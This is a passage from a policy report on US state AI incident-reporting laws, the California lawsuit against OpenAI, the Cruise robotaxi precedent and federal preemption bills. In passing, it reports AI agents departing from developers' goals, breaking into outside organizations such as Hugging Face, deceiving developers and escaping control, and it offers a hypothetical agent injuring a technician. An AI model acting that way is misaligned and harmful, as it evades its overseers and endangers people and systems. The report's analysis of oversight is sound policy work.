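Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and address the behaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI has also created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

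The first part of the reply has some force, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems broke into outside organizations, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. The claim of transparency is harder to assess while more than 50 incidents may remain undisclosed. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI published a policy of leaning towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", but it may still be reviewing older incidents.

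No court has ruled on any of the claims. If the case goes ahead, Bonta will be able to demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge will settle disputes over what OpenAI can withhold. He could then learn enough to add an SB 53 claim. The Los Angeles Times reports that his office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, which may bring in the current or former employees he needs. According to NPR, the suit accuses OpenAI of discouraging its employees from speaking up about safety.

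### How California caught Cruise

The case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows what a California regulator can do when it controls a company's permission to operate. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise staff met officials from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, Cruise showed them video only up to the first stop and did not tell them that the car had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

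Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff had tried to play it but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Staff never mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the meeting.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

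The fines were small by comparison. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. Cruise was backed by General Motors and could easily afford all three, but it needed a permit to run a driverless taxi service in California.

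Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state office comparable power over an AI developer that hides an incident. The shutdown power that California's November report proposed is for imminent threats, so it would not apply to a company that had concealed an incident but had since fixed the problem. Legislators could let a court bar a developer from releasing new models until it had handed over the missing records. They would need to limit this power carefully, because many customers may depend on a single developer, and so severe a penalty might make a company try harder to hide an old incident.

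The DMV also had advantages that an AI regulator would often lack. The crash happened on a public street and injured someone, and officials already knew about the collision. They asked for the missing footage because another agency had mentioned the dragging. Cal OES and the DFS office could similarly compare what they know, but California's limits on sharing reports would make this harder. If an incident happened inside a developer's own network, there may also be no second agency that knows about it.

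## Federal law and duplicate reporting

From January 2027, a developer could have to report a single accident to four offices in three states. Illinois has also enacted a law, modelled on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, that takes effect on the same day as New York's. All three laws let a developer file a suitable federal report in place of a state one, but none provides for substituting a report made to another state.

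### Illinois's reporting rules

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's four tests for a critical safety incident. Three of the four tests require harm that has already happened, so the Daily Herald's description of the reporting duty as covering incidents that could cause harm is too broad.

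Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Illinois left out New York's other trigger, a formal determination that an incident has occurred, so a company that is slow to make one cannot argue for a later deadline.

Illinois requires developers to report to the state's Attorney General as well as to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. In California and New York, the Attorney General sees a report only if the receiving office passes it on. The Illinois Attorney General will therefore be able to check an employee's tip against the developer's reports without asking another agency for them.

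Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits cover the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, but not its separate section on incident reporting. An auditor might find an unreported incident while checking how a company followed its framework, but doesn't have to look for one.

### One injury, three reports

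In the earlier example, an AI agent breaks a technician's wrist in a New York laboratory, and the model's developer learns all the facts at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027. Assuming this was a loss of control, the developer would owe these reports:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | DFS office | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | A determination or a reasonable belief | A reasonable belief |
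| Due | Tuesday 16 March | 09:00, Thursday 4 March | 09:00, Thursday 4 March |
| Required contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same as California | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description |
| State's first annual report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Illinois does not list internal use among a developer's required disclosures, but its reporting form must include a question about it. The three reports could therefore be nearly identical. The laboratory's location makes little difference, because the reporting duties in California and Illinois cover any incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models.

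Duplicate reporting adds little work for an event like this. The difficult part is deciding whether the accident was a loss of control, and because the definitions match, the company's lawyers can do most of that work once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common regulatory model for the states.

The common reporting model may not last, however. The DFS office could use its rule-making power to require follow-up reports that the other two states don't. If California adopted the wider definition proposed in November, some events would be reportable only there. A company would also have to give each state a consistent account of an incident, including whether a model was out of control.

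The internal-use risk summaries will create more routine duplication than the incident reports. On the normal quarterly schedule, a large frontier developer would file four summaries a year in each state, even if no incidents occurred.

### What the states can share

New York can share incident reports with agencies in other states, but California has no clear authority to do so. Illinois copied California's narrower list of recipients, so its two offices also lack clear authority to share reports with other states.

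Sharing would be most useful when a developer reports an incident to one state but not the other. If a developer reported the broken wrist to New York but not California, the DFS office could alert Cal OES, which could ask the developer why. Even a list of report dates and developer names would be enough to identify missing reports.

If New York sends California a copy of an incident report, that copy might be less confidential in California than a report the developer submits there itself. SB 53's public-records exemption, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, covers an incident report submitted to Cal OES "pursuant to this section". A copy from another state's regulator does not obviously fit that description, and New York's exemption for the copies it shares does not bind California. Cal OES might still be able to withhold the copy under a general exemption.

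The states could avoid most of these problems with a shared form that lets a developer agree to all three offices exchanging its report. If the developer sent the report to every office itself, no office would have to rely on its own sharing clause.

### Replacing a state report with a federal one

SB 53 lets Cal OES adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules. The federal document must set incident-reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.

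A developer that wants to use the substitute must declare this to Cal OES. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standards. This lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

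If the developer fails to meet the federal standards, it violates SB 53. A company could therefore break California law even if it meets the state's ordinary 15-day deadline. For example, if the designated federal rule has a 72-hour deadline and the company reports on the fifth day, it violates SB 53 because it chose to follow the stricter federal rule. Similarly, a federal guidance document that is voluntary everywhere else would become enforceable in California against a company that had promised to follow it.

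According to IRMI, New York's version has the same conditions and declaration but adds a duty to send the DFS office a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as the original, so the office would lose only control over the form.

Illinois's emergency agency "shall" designate at least one federal substitute on its website, while California and New York only permit their offices to do so. To qualify in Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. A qualifying rule could replace the whole Illinois act, not just its reporting section. If no federal rule meets all the conditions, the agency cannot make the required designation.

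### Whether a current federal rule could qualify

The best-known candidate, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, is a poor fit. It directs the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to write a rule requiring operators of services such as power, water and health care to report serious cyber incidents to the agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

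The federal act mainly requires reports from the victim of an attack, whereas SB 53 requires them from the developer of the model. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report under the federal rule even though the agent's developer did not have to. The broken wrist is not a cyber incident, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer are not either. The federal act could cover a theft of model weights if the developer counted as critical infrastructure, but such a theft is only part of one of SB 53's four tests. The two sets of standards would be hard to call substantially equivalent, whatever the details of the agency's rule.

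The federal securities rule that requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents has similar gaps, and it is meant to inform investors, not to reduce catastrophic risk.

A federal law written for frontier models would be a better match, but the proposals are still bills. The most developed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose reporting rules would probably meet California's conditions. It might not meet Illinois's, because its annual audit checks whether a company followed its safety framework, not whether it reported its incidents. LegiScan also lists an *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which went to a House committee in June.

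### What California would stop seeing

If Cal OES designated a federal substitute and every developer chose it, Cal OES might receive no incident reports from developers, because SB 53 has no equivalent of New York's duty to send copies. The annual summary would also shrink, since it covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If half the companies switched, the number of incidents in the summary could fall by about half even if models did dangerous things just as often, and readers might mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

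Enforcement would also become harder. California's Attorney General could still sue over a missing report, because a breach of the designated federal rule violates SB 53. But he would first have to find out from a federal agency whether the company had filed one.

Cal OES would still receive some information if a federal substitute replaced incident reports. The duty to send internal-use risk summaries would remain because it is in a different section of SB 53. Members of the public could still use the state's portal, and covered employees could still go to the Attorney General.

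The simplest remedy would be for California to adopt New York's copying rule. Until then, Cal OES has some bargaining power because it does not have to designate anything. It could hold off on designating until the federal agency agreed to share the reports.

### Executive action against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the US Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). SB 53 took effect on schedule in January.

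The order did not cancel either law. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right about the order itself, since only Congress, a court or the state can eliminate a state law. But a president can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court and, within limits, attach conditions to federal funding.

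In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as "impliedly preempted", meaning that a federal regulatory scheme would override them where they conflicted with it, even though Congress had not said so. Its example was Colorado's 2024 AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission lacks the power to preempt state law. The theory would be hard to apply to incident reporting, because a company can send Cal OES a confidential account of an injury without breaking any obvious federal rule.

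The Justice Department and xAI sued over the Colorado act. Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May, before any court ruled, so the suits left no precedent for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the task force's or the commission's arguments as something to watch for.

A challenger might instead argue that one state's reporting rules burden commerce in all the others. This argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's animal welfare standards for pork from other states. Reporting four items after an injury is also much less of a burden than rebuilding a farm to meet those standards.

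Political pressure has had a clearer effect. Utah's HB 286 would have required developers above the same computing threshold to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. In a February letter, the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter may not have been the only reason, though the president belongs to the party that controls Utah's legislature.

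### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered several limits on state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. A House draft in June 2026 proposed a shorter moratorium, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against a three-year moratorium.

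Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause was aimed at, which suggests that the bill could affect existing laws despite the word "new".

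The July text would have closed the state reporting channels but created a stronger federal one. Developers would have had 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could have required more information by regulation. The definition of a critical safety incident kept the four tests but dropped the injury condition from two of them, so any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would have been reportable. On most readings of "loss of control", OpenAI would have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

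Any frontier developer, including smaller ones, could have been fined up to $1 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The maximum fine for a report 30 days late would therefore have been $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

State attorneys general could have opted in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, but Cal OES and the DFS office, which are now preparing to read such reports, had no equivalent right. A state suit would have had to pause if the federal government sued over the same violations.

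The bill changed direction after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary that replaced the original clause with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal act. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

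The current bill will expire with this Congress in early January, so its supporters would need to reintroduce it. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate, and they will have too few seats in either house to override a veto. The states should therefore expect to run their own incident-reporting channels for at least part of 2027.

### The arguments over a national rule

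Supporters of a single federal rule object to what they call a patchwork of state laws. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent such a patchwork. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that conflicting definitions create uncertainty and that smaller businesses bear heavy costs, according to Keith (2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

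His association's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind. It is almost no help in judging the cost of incident reporting, where the definitions already match and perhaps half a dozen companies would do most of the filing.

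A better argument for a national channel is that incidents cross state lines. An agent trained in California can attack a company in New York through servers in Virginia, and a federal office could compare the attack with intelligence that no state agency has. At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, opposed broad preemption but agreed that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

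Fiefia argued that states should act because Congress had not, and because they can test different approaches for it to build on. He called three years "a lifetime in AI". The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, since it exposed a gap in state definitions within seven months of SB 53 taking effect, and by November California had a proposal to close it. Relying on one recipient is also risky. The July bill would have sent the reports to an official chosen by the Commerce Secretary, in an administration that had just helped to stop a state from collecting similar reports.

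Butler favoured a federal law that matches the strongest state protections and overrides state law only where the two directly conflict. Floor preemption is close to this, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. California's current reporting rules look weaker than the July bill's because their deadline is longer and their definition is narrower. If California moved to 48 hours but kept its definition, its law would be stronger on one point and weaker on the other, and a court might have to compare the state and federal laws clause by clause. Congress could avoid much of that dispute by expressly allowing states to require copies of federal reports, as New York's law already does.
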